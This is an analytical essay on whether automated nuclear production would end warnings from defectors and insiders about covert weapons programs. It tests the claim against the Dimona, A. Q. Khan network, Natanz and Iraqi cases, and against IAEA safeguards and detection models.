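# Would Automated Nuclear Production End Warnings from Defectors and Insiders?

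## The warning that people give, and why automation might end it

A state that wants to build nuclear weapons in secret has to produce plutonium or highly enriched uranium without other governments noticing. Several states have tried, and some of their efforts were discovered, wholly or partly, because someone inside or close to them talked. Production took many people and many years, so the state always ran that risk. Robots and AI could lower it. If machines did the routine running and repair of a plant, few people would be able to tell an outsider what went on inside, though the plant would still give off heat, draw power and fill buildings that satellites can photograph. The claim at issue is that automation would end warnings from people, even where the physical traces remained.

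A covert program is work on nuclear weapons, or production of material for them, that a state hides from other states and inspectors. An automated plant is a production site where machines do the routine operation and maintenance, with few or no staff.

### Why the material is the hard part

Fissile material is plutonium or highly enriched uranium that can sustain the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon. Both have to be manufactured. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope needed for a uranium weapon. Enrichment plants raise that share to above 20 percent for highly enriched uranium, and generally to around 90 percent for weapons-grade uranium. To make plutonium, operators run uranium fuel in a reactor and then separate the plutonium from the used fuel, which is called reprocessing.

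The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, treats just 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as enough for a first weapon. Yet the National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, part of a 2005 American study of nuclear monitoring, judges that building and running the facilities that produce this material are the most easily detected activities in a weapons program. Assembling a device afterwards takes little space and leaves few signs. Monitoring has therefore long treated production "as a constraint and a warning sign", as Allison and Herzog (2025) put it in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*.

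R. Scott Kemp, a professor of nuclear science and engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), connected that warning to labor in a June 2018 interview for MIT News' *Explained*. He said that producing either material is "a major operation that requires people and time", and that traditional intelligence has some chance of finding the program because many people take part. He cautioned that such intelligence can be unreliable, especially in closed societies like North Korea. Kemp was arguing for better sensors, so he had no reason to overstate the value of human sources.

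The National Academies committee was more confident. It estimated that even a state with experience in nuclear weapons technology would need at least several hundred people for a completely clandestine program, and that a leak or defection by one of them could expose it. The committee expected human sources to be much less valuable against a hidden stockpile than against a working plant, because a stockpile sits in an ordinary building and needs little upkeep, so very few people have to know about it. Automation would make a plant somewhat more like a stockpile in this respect. But the committee also called human intelligence the surest way to locate a hidden stockpile, because satellites and radiation detectors have so little to detect. Having fewer workers therefore means fewer people who could talk, but it also makes each of them more important where physical traces are faint.

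### Insiders and what they can supply

An insider is anyone who knows of a covert program through work in it, for it or around it, including suppliers and officials as well as plant workers. A defector is an insider who leaves the state and tells others what they know. A recruited agent stays in place and secretly reports to a foreign intelligence service. A whistleblower discloses information on their own initiative, to the public or to an authority. The categories overlap, since a technician who goes abroad and approaches a newspaper is both a defector and a whistleblower.

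Some arms-control specialists have wanted to make whistleblowing a formal part of disarmament. Under societal verification, an idea that the physicist Joseph Rotblat set out in the early 1990s, citizens and workers monitor an arms agreement and report violations. In the version the National Academies committee described, each state would pass laws that forbid taking part in prohibited activities, require people to report them to an international commission, and grant immunity to those who do. The committee thought this could deter violations as well as detect them. A government could screen its staff for likely whistleblowers, but it could never be sure that they would all stay loyal. A government that needed hardly any staff would have much less to fear from whistleblowers, and might start a program it would otherwise have judged too risky.

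The value of an insider's information depends on what outsiders already know. It can be a first discovery, revealing a program or site that nobody outside suspected. It can show the purpose of a known site, such as one that satellites have photographed for years but analysts still disagree about. Or it can add detail about progress or intent, such as how far the engineers have got or whether the leadership has decided to build a weapon. Only the first two count as insider warning in the strict sense. The third can matter just as much to a government deciding what to do, but it concerns a program the government already knows about.

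The famous cases differ in how much foreign governments already knew. When Mordechai Vanunu, the Israeli technician, described the work at his site, foreign governments already knew about the site. It is harder to establish who knew what before the exposure of Iran's Natanz plant and of the network through which the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology. Automation would also affect the three sorts of information unequally. Plant workers can reveal that a plant exists and often what it makes. Political leaders, senior officials and weapons designers know the intent behind it, and robots on the plant floor would not replace any of them.

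### Inspectors, intelligence services and the tip-off

Safeguards are the inspections and accounting the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Inspectors visit the sites a state has declared, compare its records with its reports, verify the inventory, take environmental samples, and install seals and cameras. This system is weak because it starts from the state's own declaration. In 1991 the world learned that Iraq had run an extensive secret nuclear program that safeguards had largely missed. Allison and Herzog recount that this discovery helped bring about the Additional Protocol.

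The Additional Protocol is a legal agreement that a state concludes on top of its basic safeguards agreement. According to the IAEA, a principal aim is to provide assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities, and the protocol gives inspectors wider rights of access to information and sites. They may take environmental samples beyond declared locations, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening measures*. Many states have a protocol in force, but not all. In a statement to the agency's board in June 2026, the Japanese diplomat Shimizu counted 140 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. Even when a state has both, the IAEA cannot always draw a conclusion about all of its nuclear material. For 2024, the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 of the 137 states that then had both agreements.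 For 61 of the others, its conclusion covered only declared material.

Inspectors with a right to visit undeclared places still need to know which ones to visit. A tip-off is information about where sensors, analysts or inspectors should look. It often comes from national intelligence services, which have satellites, intercepted communications and human sources that the IAEA lacks. Kemp told MIT News that the most powerful insights into Iran's program came from traditional intelligence rather than IAEA inspections. He also said the agency had used its extra access there to visit facilities outside Iran's declared program at least 60 times. An insider's report can therefore be useful long before anyone can prove it, if inspectors can follow it up.

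Iran suspended the Additional Protocol in February 2021, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research group in Washington. Since the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, it has also kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany called this refusal "stonewalling" at the IAEA's November 2026 board meeting. That same month, the United States offered up to $20 million and possible relocation for information on Iran's nuclear facilities, equipment and scientific personnel, according to the Hindustan Times' *US offers reward up to $20 million for Iran's nuclear program information*. Iran complained about the offer in a letter to the IAEA, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while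 it is under threat* (Liechtenstein, 2026). The size of the reward suggests that the American government, despite its satellites, thinks people in the program know things it cannot find out otherwise, though it does not prove that insiders will provide that information.

### The argument as four premises

The case that automation would end this kind of warning rests on four premises:

1. Insiders supplied much of the warning about past covert programs.
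2. Automation sharply cuts the number of insiders.
3. Fewer insiders means less warning.
4. Nothing else fills the gap.

All four can be tested against evidence, and none is obviously true as stated. If automation halves the number of people who know, or if sensors recover part of what insiders used to provide, warnings become less likely or arrive later. That is a serious loss, but it is not an end to warnings.

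The history of centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that do nearly all of the world's enrichment, already weakens the historical premise. In a lecture at MIT in the fall of 2025, Kemp called centrifuge programs "almost impossible to detect by technical means." He said that Libya's went undetected for 16 years and China's for roughly 21, and that American intelligence did not officially conclude that the Soviet Union had centrifuges until 34 years after the first Soviet plant. All these programs employed people, and for decades those people gave Washington no warning that it acted on, so a large workforce does not guarantee a warning. Kemp attributed part of the Soviet delay to analysts who could not believe that Moscow had abandoned the older method that the United States used, and a source might have met the same disbelief.

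Iran is the more awkward case on Kemp's list because its program was not discovered through insider warning as defined above. Kemp dated the program's start to 1985 and its discovery to around 1991, long before Natanz became public, and said it was discovered because someone was watching people involved in the Iranian and Pakistani programs. Those people gave the program away by what they did, without having to talk, and automation might remove that kind of warning too. Shaw, Williams and colleagues interviewed 32 experts for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (2025) and described how phones, networks and commercial data now make the members of large workforces easier to identify. They were worried about attacks on the staff of existing nuclear forces, but the same traces could help an intelligence service find a covert program. A plant with no staff would leave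 no such traces, but its suppliers and managers would still leave some.

The number of insiders has varied enormously even without automation. K-25, the American wartime enrichment plant, employed 12,000 people, according to Kemp's lecture. South Africa's secret weapons program, which built six bombs, reportedly employed 1,000 people in total and never more than 300 at a time, according to the National Academies committee. The two figures are not directly comparable, because thousands more South Africans probably worked in uranium mining, conversion and enrichment that the state did not keep secret. Development can require even fewer people. An Australian centrifuge project that Kemp described never employed more than six. Most insiders therefore come from building and running plants, so automation would have to extend to that work to make a large difference.

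Automation may reach the physical work of nuclear production late. In *The industrial explosion*, a 2025 analysis of what happens when robots replace human physical labor, Forethought expects machines to take over physical tasks after cognitive ones, partly because cognitive tasks are less varied. Allison and Herzog similarly warn that AI models may soon substitute for the skilled personnel whom a weapons program has traditionally needed. If automation follows that order, a covert program would first stop needing some of its scientists and engineers, who understand its purpose best, while it still needed builders and technicians. Even a fully automated plant would have insiders, because someone has to order it, pay for it, supply it and collect what it makes.

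Whether a smaller workforce leaks less, and by how much, depends partly on the kind of insider. A whistleblower comes forward unasked, so a state with fewer workers is less likely to employ one. An intelligence service chooses whom to recruit, and it may need only one person with the right access, whether the program employs 50 people or 500. But a state can watch each worker more closely if there are only 50. The National Academies committee's remark that one leak could be enough explains both why hundreds of workers endanger a secret and why a few dozen still might.

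Sensors are the obvious substitute for warnings from insiders. They can detect physical signatures, which are observable traces of production such as heat, emissions, buildings, power use or traffic. Reactors have much stronger signatures than centrifuge plants. Kemp's 2016 review, *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, found that nobody had yet deployed a robust system for detecting covert programs from environmental traces. Kemp attributed this partly to cost, the limits of detectors and simple countermeasures. Shaw and colleagues interviewed senior experts in nuclear security and technology and concluded that new technology undermines confidence that clandestine programs can be found, though it also opens ways to strengthen arms control.

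Allison and Herzog tried to quantify this contest. Their model scores proliferators' ability to evade detection, which starts at 20, and the rest of the world's ability to detect them, which starts at 50. The evasion score rises smoothly as commercial technology improves, while the detection score rises in occasional jumps, usually after a crisis. The model assumes a 5 percent chance each year that some state makes a secret attempt, and the gap between the scores determines how likely the attempt is to go undetected. If AI progress levels off, the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years is 16 percent. If the relevant capabilities double every seven months, the chance is 33 percent, or 76 percent if the model also allows more states to try as hiding gets easier.

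Large early investments in detection nearly eliminate the risk in the slow case. In the fast case they barely change it unless the model includes the extra attempts, in which case they cut the expected number of undetected attempts by more than a third. Allison and Herzog offer the model as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast, and the starting scores are their own judgments. The model also has no separate term for how many people know about a program, so it cannot show how much of the detectors' initial lead depends on insiders.

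## Dimona, the Khan network and Natanz: what the insiders revealed

People who argue that insiders expose covert programs usually cite Israel's nuclear complex at Dimona, A. Q. Khan's smuggling network or Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. In all three cases, at least one government knew something before the famous source spoke. Declassified files, court evidence and later technical work show roughly how much those governments knew.

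### Dimona in 1960

In October 1957 Israel signed a secret agreement with France for a reactor to produce plutonium, and early the next year it began building near Dimona, in the Negev Desert. The US government took almost three years to work out what the site was. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) traces the delay through declassified American documents.

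American officials had leads from the start. In April 1958 Ernst Bergmann, the chairman of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, told an American diplomat that Israel planned an "experimental" reactor. Analysts assumed he meant the small research reactor that an American company was installing at Nahal Soreq. In June 1959 the Norwegian foreign ministry told an official of the US Atomic Energy Commission that Norway was selling Israel heavy water, which some plutonium-producing reactors need. The American embassy in Oslo sent a record of the conversation to Washington, where it stayed at the middle levels of two agencies until senior officials first read it in December 1960.

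Dino Brugioni, who worked at the CIA's photographic center, later said that American U-2 spy planes had photographed excavations near Beersheba in 1958 and that interpreters had judged them a probable nuclear site. By his account, the center's director showed the pictures to President Eisenhower and to the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, and neither reacted. If Brugioni was right, imagery identified Dimona two years before anyone talked, but the finding led to no action. Cohen and Burr, however, call it a puzzle how much the U-2 photographs showed and whether the intelligence agencies were sharing them. The official review of the episode never explicitly mentions the flights.

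The tip that prompted Washington to investigate was third-hand and partly wrong. In late July 1960 an employee of the company that had installed the Soreq reactor told US embassy staff in Tel Aviv that French personnel were building a 60-megawatt power reactor near Beersheba. He had heard this from an Israeli oil executive. The report took several weeks to reach nuclear specialists in Washington, and their questions went out in October at routine priority.

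Diplomatic inquiries mostly produced denials. When the American ambassador's party asked about the site during a helicopter tour in September, an Israeli Treasury official told them it was a textile plant. In November a member of the French atomic energy commission flatly denied that it was helping Israel build a power reactor, which was literally true because the reactor at Dimona was not meant to generate power. British and American military attachés had more success, and photographs from the last months of 1960 clearly show the reactor dome.

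American officials still needed someone to tell them what the reactor was for. Henry Gomberg, a professor of nuclear engineering at the University of Michigan, visited Israel that autumn as a consultant on nuclear education. His hosts had clearly been told to be careful, but he noticed that they were training far more people than Israel's declared projects needed. At one institute, someone let slip that a laboratory expected to work with gram quantities of plutonium. Gomberg concluded that Israel was building a large secret reactor that could make weapons-grade plutonium, and he reported this to officials in Washington on December 1. A week later, a national intelligence estimate found that plutonium for weapons was "at least one major purpose" of the site. The National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed* calls Gomberg's testimony the final "proof", although his estimate of the reactor's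 power, about 250 megawatts, was several times too high.

An official review in January 1961 concluded that the agencies could have understood Israel's intentions at least a year earlier if they had properly interpreted the information they already had. Cohen and Burr think earlier discovery might have mattered a great deal, because American pressure on France and Norway could have ended the project while it still depended on those countries.

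People were essential to this discovery, but none of those who talked to the Americans worked at Dimona. The oil executive, the company employee and the visiting professor were insiders only in a loose sense, having learned about the project through work near it. They tipped off the Americans and helped identify the site's purpose, and the attachés' photographs then supported their accounts. Even if Israel had staffed the reactor with only a handful of people, it would have faced the same risk from gossip in its small technical community.

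After Dimona was discovered, Washington did not reach a firm view of the site for most of the 1960s, although it had human reports, its own inspectors and at least one correct analysis. An American intelligence report from December 1960 stated without qualification that Dimona would include a plant for separating plutonium. According to Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, every later American assessment they know of treated that as unsettled until the late 1960s. American scientists had been visiting the site since May 1961. Israeli sources also provided information. A number of them told the American embassy about the state of the program in February 1967, according to i24NEWS's *Evidence shows US knew about Israeli nuclear program in 1960s*.

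### What Vanunu added in 1986

By the 1980s outsiders had long suspected that Israel had nuclear weapons. In 1982 the French writer Pierre Péan published a book describing how France helped build the reactor at Dimona and the plant that separates plutonium from its used fuel. But nobody who worked in that plant had come forward, and outsiders could only guess how much plutonium it made.

Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Dimona from November 1976 to October 1985, partly in Machon 2, the underground building where Israel separated plutonium and made weapon components. On two consecutive nights in September 1985, he secretly took about sixty color photographs there, including shots of a control room and models of bomb parts. He and about 180 other workers then lost their jobs in what management called a cost-cutting drive, though security officers had also grown worried about his political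 contacts with Arab students. He left Israel in January 1986 with the photographs and his notes.

The Sunday Times of London questioned him for four weeks before publishing anything. It invited Frank Barnaby, a nuclear physicist who had worked at Britain's weapons laboratory, to look for scientific flaws in his account. It also showed the photographs and a transcript to Theodore Taylor, a former American bomb designer. Both men believed him. Taylor said the Israeli program was considerably more advanced than any earlier report he knew of indicated.

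On October 5, 1986, *Revealed* (Hounam, 1986) reported that Dimona was producing 40 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for 10 bombs, and that Israel had added equipment for thermonuclear weapons within the previous six years. The scientists the newspaper consulted calculated that Israel had built between 100 and 200 weapons, about ten times the previous estimates. Vanunu had not counted any warheads. The scientists inferred the size of the arsenal from his plutonium figures, so any error in those figures would also have made their estimate wrong.

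Later researchers have checked the plutonium figures twice. In *Estimating Plutonium Production at Israel's Dimona Reactor*, Glaser and Miller (2011) found that Vanunu's data implied about 36 kilograms a year, which would have required the reactor to run at roughly 140 megawatts. They noted reasons for doubt, including that the cooling towers look the same in satellite pictures taken since the 1970s, although the operators could have replaced the equipment inside them.

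Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin (2021) went back to the transcripts in *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel's Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020*. They found that the separation plant would have produced about 21 kilograms of plutonium a year if it ran at the normal rate Vanunu gave, around the clock for 242 days a year. They settled on 20 kilograms a year for his time there and called the figure of 35 to 40 "most likely incorrect". Vanunu had reported how many pieces of plutonium metal the plant made each week, and they suggest that some of this metal was old material that Israel was recycling into new weapons. A technician would have had no way of telling it from newly produced plutonium. Even 20 kilograms a year would require a reactor of about 86 megawatts, more than twice its original capacity, and they say that public information cannot confirm such an upgrade.

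The annual rates in the 2021 paper are about half of Vanunu's, but they still add up to roughly 390 kilograms of plutonium between 1964 and 1986. At the newspaper's own figure of four kilograms a bomb, that is enough for just under 100 weapons, the bottom of its range, though some of the plutonium may not have gone into weapons. Vanunu therefore greatly overstated the rate of production but was roughly right about the scale of the program. He was least reliable on matters outside his own work. He said that Dimona was also enriching uranium with centrifuges and lasers, but he had no access to those areas and could give no details. Glaser and Miller find the claim plausible, given Israel's known interest in both methods, but know of no public information that supports his claim of a working production plant.

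Israeli agents kidnapped Vanunu before the story appeared, and a court tried him in secret and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Prime Minister Shimon Peres told his cabinet what Israel had always said, that it would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the region, JTA's *Peres* (1986) reported. There is now broad agreement that Vanunu's information was genuine. JTA's *Behind the Headlines* reported that some observers at first suspected Israel had planted the story to warn off Syria, but the kidnapping and the long sentence make that hard to believe.

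*Israel's nuclear ambiguity*, an article published at the time, observed that the revelations were not entirely new but now had an identifiable source. Other assessments soon drew on his account, including a 1987 Carnegie Endowment report described in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). Israel was still operating its reactor when Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin wrote in 2021.

Vanunu gave the first detailed account of production at Dimona and made it public with photographs, 26 years after American intelligence had correctly judged the site's purpose. He was one of the ordinary operating staff, whom an automated plant would hardly need. Satellites could not have shown what he described, because the separation plant was underground.

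### The Khan network and the Tinner family

Khan helped build Pakistan's enrichment program and then sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. His network had more than 50 key members in several countries. James Lawler, a former CIA officer who worked against it, has said the agency followed Khan's purchases for Pakistan for years but was "very slow" to imagine that he would sell to others. Analysts grasped the scale of his exports only in the 1990s, when they pieced together buying patterns on different continents. The Statesman's *How the CIA dismantled AQ Khan's nuclear network* also reports Lawler's account of front companies the CIA set up to sell faulty equipment to secret programs. American intelligence therefore knew about the exports before its best-known informant helped stop them.

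That informant was Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer. His father Friedrich had supplied Khan since the 1970s, and his brother Marco handled the family firm's accounts. From the late 1990s the family made and bought centrifuge parts for Libya. Urs oversaw production at the Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE) factory in Shah Alam, Malaysia. At least one of the other firms that made parts for the family did not know what it was building, according to Swissinfo's *Lessons not yet learned in Tinner nuclear case*. Urs knew what the parts were, who had ordered them and when they would ship.

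In August 2003 workers in Malaysia loaded five containers of centrifuge parts onto a ship. OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*, which reproduces a New York Times report, describes how the CIA had penetrated the Malaysian factory and American satellites followed the cargo to Dubai, where it was moved to a German-owned ship, the BBC China. That autumn the authorities seized the containers at the Italian port of Taranto. Libya renounced its nuclear weapons program by the end of the year and let American, British and IAEA investigators into the country.

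In a documentary for Swiss television, Urs Tinner said that he had told the CIA about the shipment. The agency did not comment, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss man secretly helped CIA in nuclear sting*. Other accounts fit his claim. In early 2005, the German magazine Focus had linked him to the seizure. The journalist Ron Suskind wrote in *The One Percent Doctrine* that the CIA timed the seizure to coincide with Tinner's departure from Malaysia, and that Tinner took his personnel file and a hard disk of technical drawings with him. In Arms Control Wonk's *Urs Tinner* (2006), the nonproliferation scholar Jeffrey Lewis found Suskind's account credible but complained that it cited almost no sources.

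The seizure shows how insiders and satellites can work together, since a satellite can follow a container halfway around the world once an insider has identified it. It is less clear how much the seizure led Libya to disarm, because the people who credit it most strongly, Lawler and the Tinners, were all involved. Lawler recalled that the Libyans admitted to the program when American negotiators showed them the captured parts.

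#### When the CIA recruited the Tinners

In August 2008 the New York Times reported, citing unnamed officials, that the CIA had recruited Urs Tinner in 2000 and that he later brought in his father and brother. The agency paid the family $10 million over four years, some of it in a suitcase of cash, according to the summary in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Suskind's account dated the recruitment to the 1990s.

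The family gave a Swiss court a different account. David Albright and Michael Rietz of the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, attended the trial in September 2012. They report in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* that Friedrich Tinner testified he had made the first contact with the CIA himself. The family then signed a contract with a CIA front company, dated June 18, 2003, for $1 million plus daily fees and payment for special jobs. Urs did not contradict him. A Swiss parliamentary committee also placed the start in June 2003, but it described six CIA agents approaching Marco on June 21 with what they said was a search warrant. That was three days after the date on the contract, so even the accounts that agree on the month are not fully consistent.

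The payments are also unclear. The judges presented evidence that the family had received 25.6 million Swiss francs, of which 22.5 million came from Khan's deputy, B. S. A. Tahir. About 3 million came from everyone else, including 800,000 from the CIA's front company at the end of 2003. Either most of the reported $10 million never passed through the accounts the judges knew about, or the figure is too high. The judges suspected hidden money but could not establish the total, because the Swiss government had destroyed most of the accounting records and the United States had refused legal help.

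Albright's Institute for Science and International Security published business documents that it considered evidence against an early recruitment date for Urs Tinner. *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) includes papers from around March 2002 that show Tinner making sure the aluminum was good enough for centrifuge parts. The institute thought this was hard to reconcile with his claim that he had sabotaged components. The papers do count against that claim, at least for that period, but they are weaker evidence about when he was recruited, because an informant who wanted to stay in place would also have had to do his job properly. The institute itself allowed that he might have been a reluctant source before 2003.

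Some early contact between the CIA and Urs Tinner seems likely. In WHYY's *Peddling armageddon*, an interview about a book on the network, the journalist Douglas Frantz described a CIA officer code-named Mad Dog (Lawler's nickname) who recruited a Swiss machinist with drinks, dinners and blackmail. On the best reading of the evidence, the CIA may have had some access to Urs from about 2000, but the whole family's documented cooperation began in June 2003. Albright (2008), in *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs*, reached a similar view and found no evidence of substantial, continuing help from Urs in the earlier years.

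The earlier date would make the CIA's penetration look longer and more impressive, but it would also mean that the agency had a source inside the network for about three years while the network kept supplying Libya. Frantz accused the CIA of this kind of failure to act on what it knew. A recruited agent can give his handlers good information for years without anyone else receiving a warning.

#### What the Tinners kept back

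The family's cooperation also had limits. In 2004 Swiss investigators seized the Tinners' computers and found encrypted designs for nuclear weapons. These weapons were smaller and more advanced than the Chinese warhead, tested in 1966, whose design Libya had bought from Khan. Pakistani officials were alarmed to recognize the designs as probably their own. Albright concluded that the Tinners had apparently never told the CIA about them. According to the Swiss parliamentary committee, the agents who visited Marco Tinner in June 2003 might have had access to his data, so the CIA may have missed the designs or left them in place. In either case, the agency's own informants had not led it to the most dangerous material they held. A senior IAEA official feared that other people already had copies.

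The Swiss government later ordered the destruction of about 900,000 of the seized files, partly at the urging of the United States, according to Physics Today's *Swiss nuclear proliferation smuggling case had CIA link* (2008). Prosecutors found enough surviving copies to continue. The Tinners pleaded guilty in 2012 and received sentences that required no more prison time. The judges accepted the plea bargain reluctantly. They refused to treat the work for the CIA as an important mitigating factor because the family would not say what they had done, and the judges thought the main motives had been fear and money.

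Even so, the CIA's information on the network had large effects. Rediff's *I'm going to kill that son of a* (2025) reports that CIA director George Tenet confronted Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, with what Lawler called "absolutely incontrovertible evidence" of Khan's sales. Khan confessed in 2004, and Pakistan pardoned him but kept him under house arrest for several years.

The CIA already knew of the Khan network before Urs Tinner informed on it. He supplied details and, most importantly, timing, which led to the capture of equipment that Libya could not explain away and so gave physical evidence for what had been suspected. It is unclear whether he was also the first to reveal Libya's enrichment program, because what happened before 2003 is disputed. Tinner was a supplier who never worked at a Libyan plant, and automation would not remove insiders like him.

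### Natanz and the exiles

The argument over when Tinner was recruited also affects the history of Natanz. The New York Times credited the family with helping to reveal Iran's nuclear work, and Lewis used Suskind's early date to help explain how the United States could have known about Natanz before the public did. If the cooperation began only in June 2003, it can't explain that, because the plant had already been public knowledge for ten months.

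On August 14, 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), an exiled opposition group, held a press conference in Washington. Its spokesman, Alireza Jafarzadeh, described two secret nuclear sites under construction, at Natanz and Arak, and accused Iran of using front companies to buy equipment for them. Both sites were real, but the NCRI was wrong about the purpose of Natanz. It said the plant would make reactor fuel, when Iran was building it to enrich uranium with centrifuges.

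The Institute for Science and International Security bought commercial satellite images and corrected the error in December. It judged that fuel fabrication was unlikely and that the buildings looked most like a centrifuge plant. Its analyst Corey Hinderstein was the first person to say so publicly, on CNN. The institute said at the time that it had found the two sites using information the NCRI released. The exiles' announcement therefore gave researchers without access to secret intelligence a real lead, even though its central claim was wrong.

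Governments were already examining the sites before the exiles announced them. On December 23, 2002, the reporter Mark Hibbs wrote in the trade publication Nuclear Fuel that American analysts had suspected an enrichment plant at Natanz for about a year, based partly on high-resolution imagery, supported by information about Iran's purchases. Hibbs also reported that, about six months earlier, the United States had given the IAEA the precise coordinates of both sites, and the agency had assigned a few staff to examine commercial satellite photographs. Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), another post by Lewis, quotes the report at length and adds that Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, confirmed the timing to the Associated Press. *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002–2006* (Gerami and Goldschmidt, 2012) also places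 the American briefing before the press conference, by nearly three months.

Tenet insisted in 2004 that it was "flat wrong" to say his agencies had been surprised, and other officials told Newsweek in 2005 that all the exiles' major revelations had already reached policymakers in secret reports. Intelligence officials have an obvious interest in saying they knew first, so these statements are weak evidence on their own. Hibbs's article is better evidence because it appeared within months of the events and ElBaradei, who did not work for the American government, supported its date for the briefing.

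The strongest statement on the other side came from John Negroponte, a former director of national intelligence, who told PBS that sources inside Iran who opposed the regime had revealed the enrichment work. The NCRI publicized the remark as proof of its claim. Lewis (2007), in *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz*, replied that Negroponte had taken up that post only in 2005 and that his comment did not change the order of events. Lewis is right about the order, but Negroponte may have meant only that the exiles made the plant public, which is true.

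It is much less clear where the NCRI got its information. The group credits the resistance inside Iran. Lewis thinks someone leaked the American findings to the group around the time the United States briefed the IAEA, and that the exiles got details wrong when they repeated them. Another theory is that Israeli intelligence passed the information to the group. The Christian Science Monitor's *Imminent Iran nuclear threat?* calls this "widely believed" but cites no witness or document. This is possible, and an intelligence service might well prefer to release information through someone else, but the only public evidence for it is that many people believe it.

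The NCRI's mistake does not settle the question either. A construction worker could have known that a building was for the nuclear program without knowing what would go into it, and might well have guessed fuel production. The site's purpose could just as easily have been lost in a secondhand leak. An Israeli official who knew that purpose would have had little reason to leave it out, except to protect a source. So the NCRI may not have had an insider at Natanz, and a historian who counts the case as a success for human sources is relying on the group's own word.

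Human sources may still have contributed secretly. Hibbs did not say how American analysts learned about Iran's purchases, and the information could have come from intercepted messages, trade records or people in the supply chain. Several member states had also briefed the IAEA since the early 1990s about possible undeclared work in Iran. But nothing in the public record shows that an informant first pointed the United States to Natanz. The documented American sources from before August 2002 are satellite images and procurement data, and the better-known recruitments of Iranian scientists came years later.

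The press conference mattered because it was public. The IAEA already had the coordinates, but its inspectors needed Iran's permission to visit. Under its safeguards agreement at the time, Iran did not have to open a new plant to inspection until six months before nuclear material arrived. After August 2002, Iran had to answer questions publicly. It canceled a visit by ElBaradei planned for December, and the IAEA then expected to visit in February 2003. Gerami and Goldschmidt say that the revelations led to one of the most intensive inspections in the agency's history, although its board took more than two years to formally declare that Iran had broken its obligations.

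The NCRI therefore publicized Natanz but did not discover it, and it misidentified the plant's purpose. American analysts had already secretly identified the site, and it was Hinderstein who identified it publicly. The exiles created political pressure that a confidential briefing had not, but anyone who had the coordinates and was willing to publish them could have done the same.

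## How other covert programs came to light

None of the three famous cases is a clean example of an insider exposing a program that nobody abroad suspected. Iraq comes closer, because in 1991 a defector described a whole branch of Iraqi uranium enrichment that American intelligence had missed. But he came forward only after Iraq had lost a war, and thousands of his colleagues had kept the secret for years. In the other known programs, the publicly known role of insiders ranges from large to none.

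### Iraq before and after the Gulf War

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a reactor that France was helping Iraq build. Iraq then had to decide whether to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards. Saddam Hussein asked Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, who became the program's scientific head, whether staying in would hinder secret nuclear work. Jaffar said it would make no difference. David Kay, who had led three IAEA inspections in Iraq, repeats Jaffar's account of this exchange in *Iraqi Inspections* (Kay, 1993).

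Iraq built a very large program while staying in the treaty. Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimated that it employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Experts who spoke to the press in September 1991 gave a lower total of 10,000 or more. Even the lower figure is many times the several hundred people the National Academies committee thought a secret program would need.

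According to the Wilson Center's *Proliferation Watch* (2013), American analysts concluded in 1979 that Iraq was secretly seeking a weapons capability, although they had no hard evidence, and a 1989 estimate recorded that Iraqi attempts to buy centrifuge parts had been uncovered and stopped. But the analysts missed Iraq's calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes with large magnets. The United States had used calutrons to make material for its first bombs, then abandoned them as slow and inefficient. American analysts assumed that Iraq would not bother with them, the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991) reported. Kay called this "mirror imaging", the assumption that other countries will do things the way one's own country did.

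A human source did point to the main calutron site before the Americans knew what it was. When the war began in January 1991, they had what Kay described as "very low-grade human intelligence" about a possible nuclear site at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Photo interpreters saw none of the features they expected of an important nuclear plant and did not believe the report. Planners put Tarmiya on a secondary target list, and a pilot with bombs left over happened to hit it. Photographs taken 48 hours later showed more than a hundred people and five huge cranes pulling giant discs out of the wreckage. American forces then destroyed the site without knowing what the discs were.

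The first full account came from an engineer who drove up to an American checkpoint in northern Iraq in May 1991 and asked for asylum. He described the calutrons and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Important Iraq Nuclear Facilities Survived, Defector Says* (1991), said that much of the program had survived the bombing. That July, Iraq admitted to three secret enrichment programs. The engineer was less reliable on matters he had not seen. According to press reports, he claimed that Iraq had made 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, while UN inspectors estimated that it could have made 3 kilograms at most. Vanunu's figures for Dimona had a similar weakness.

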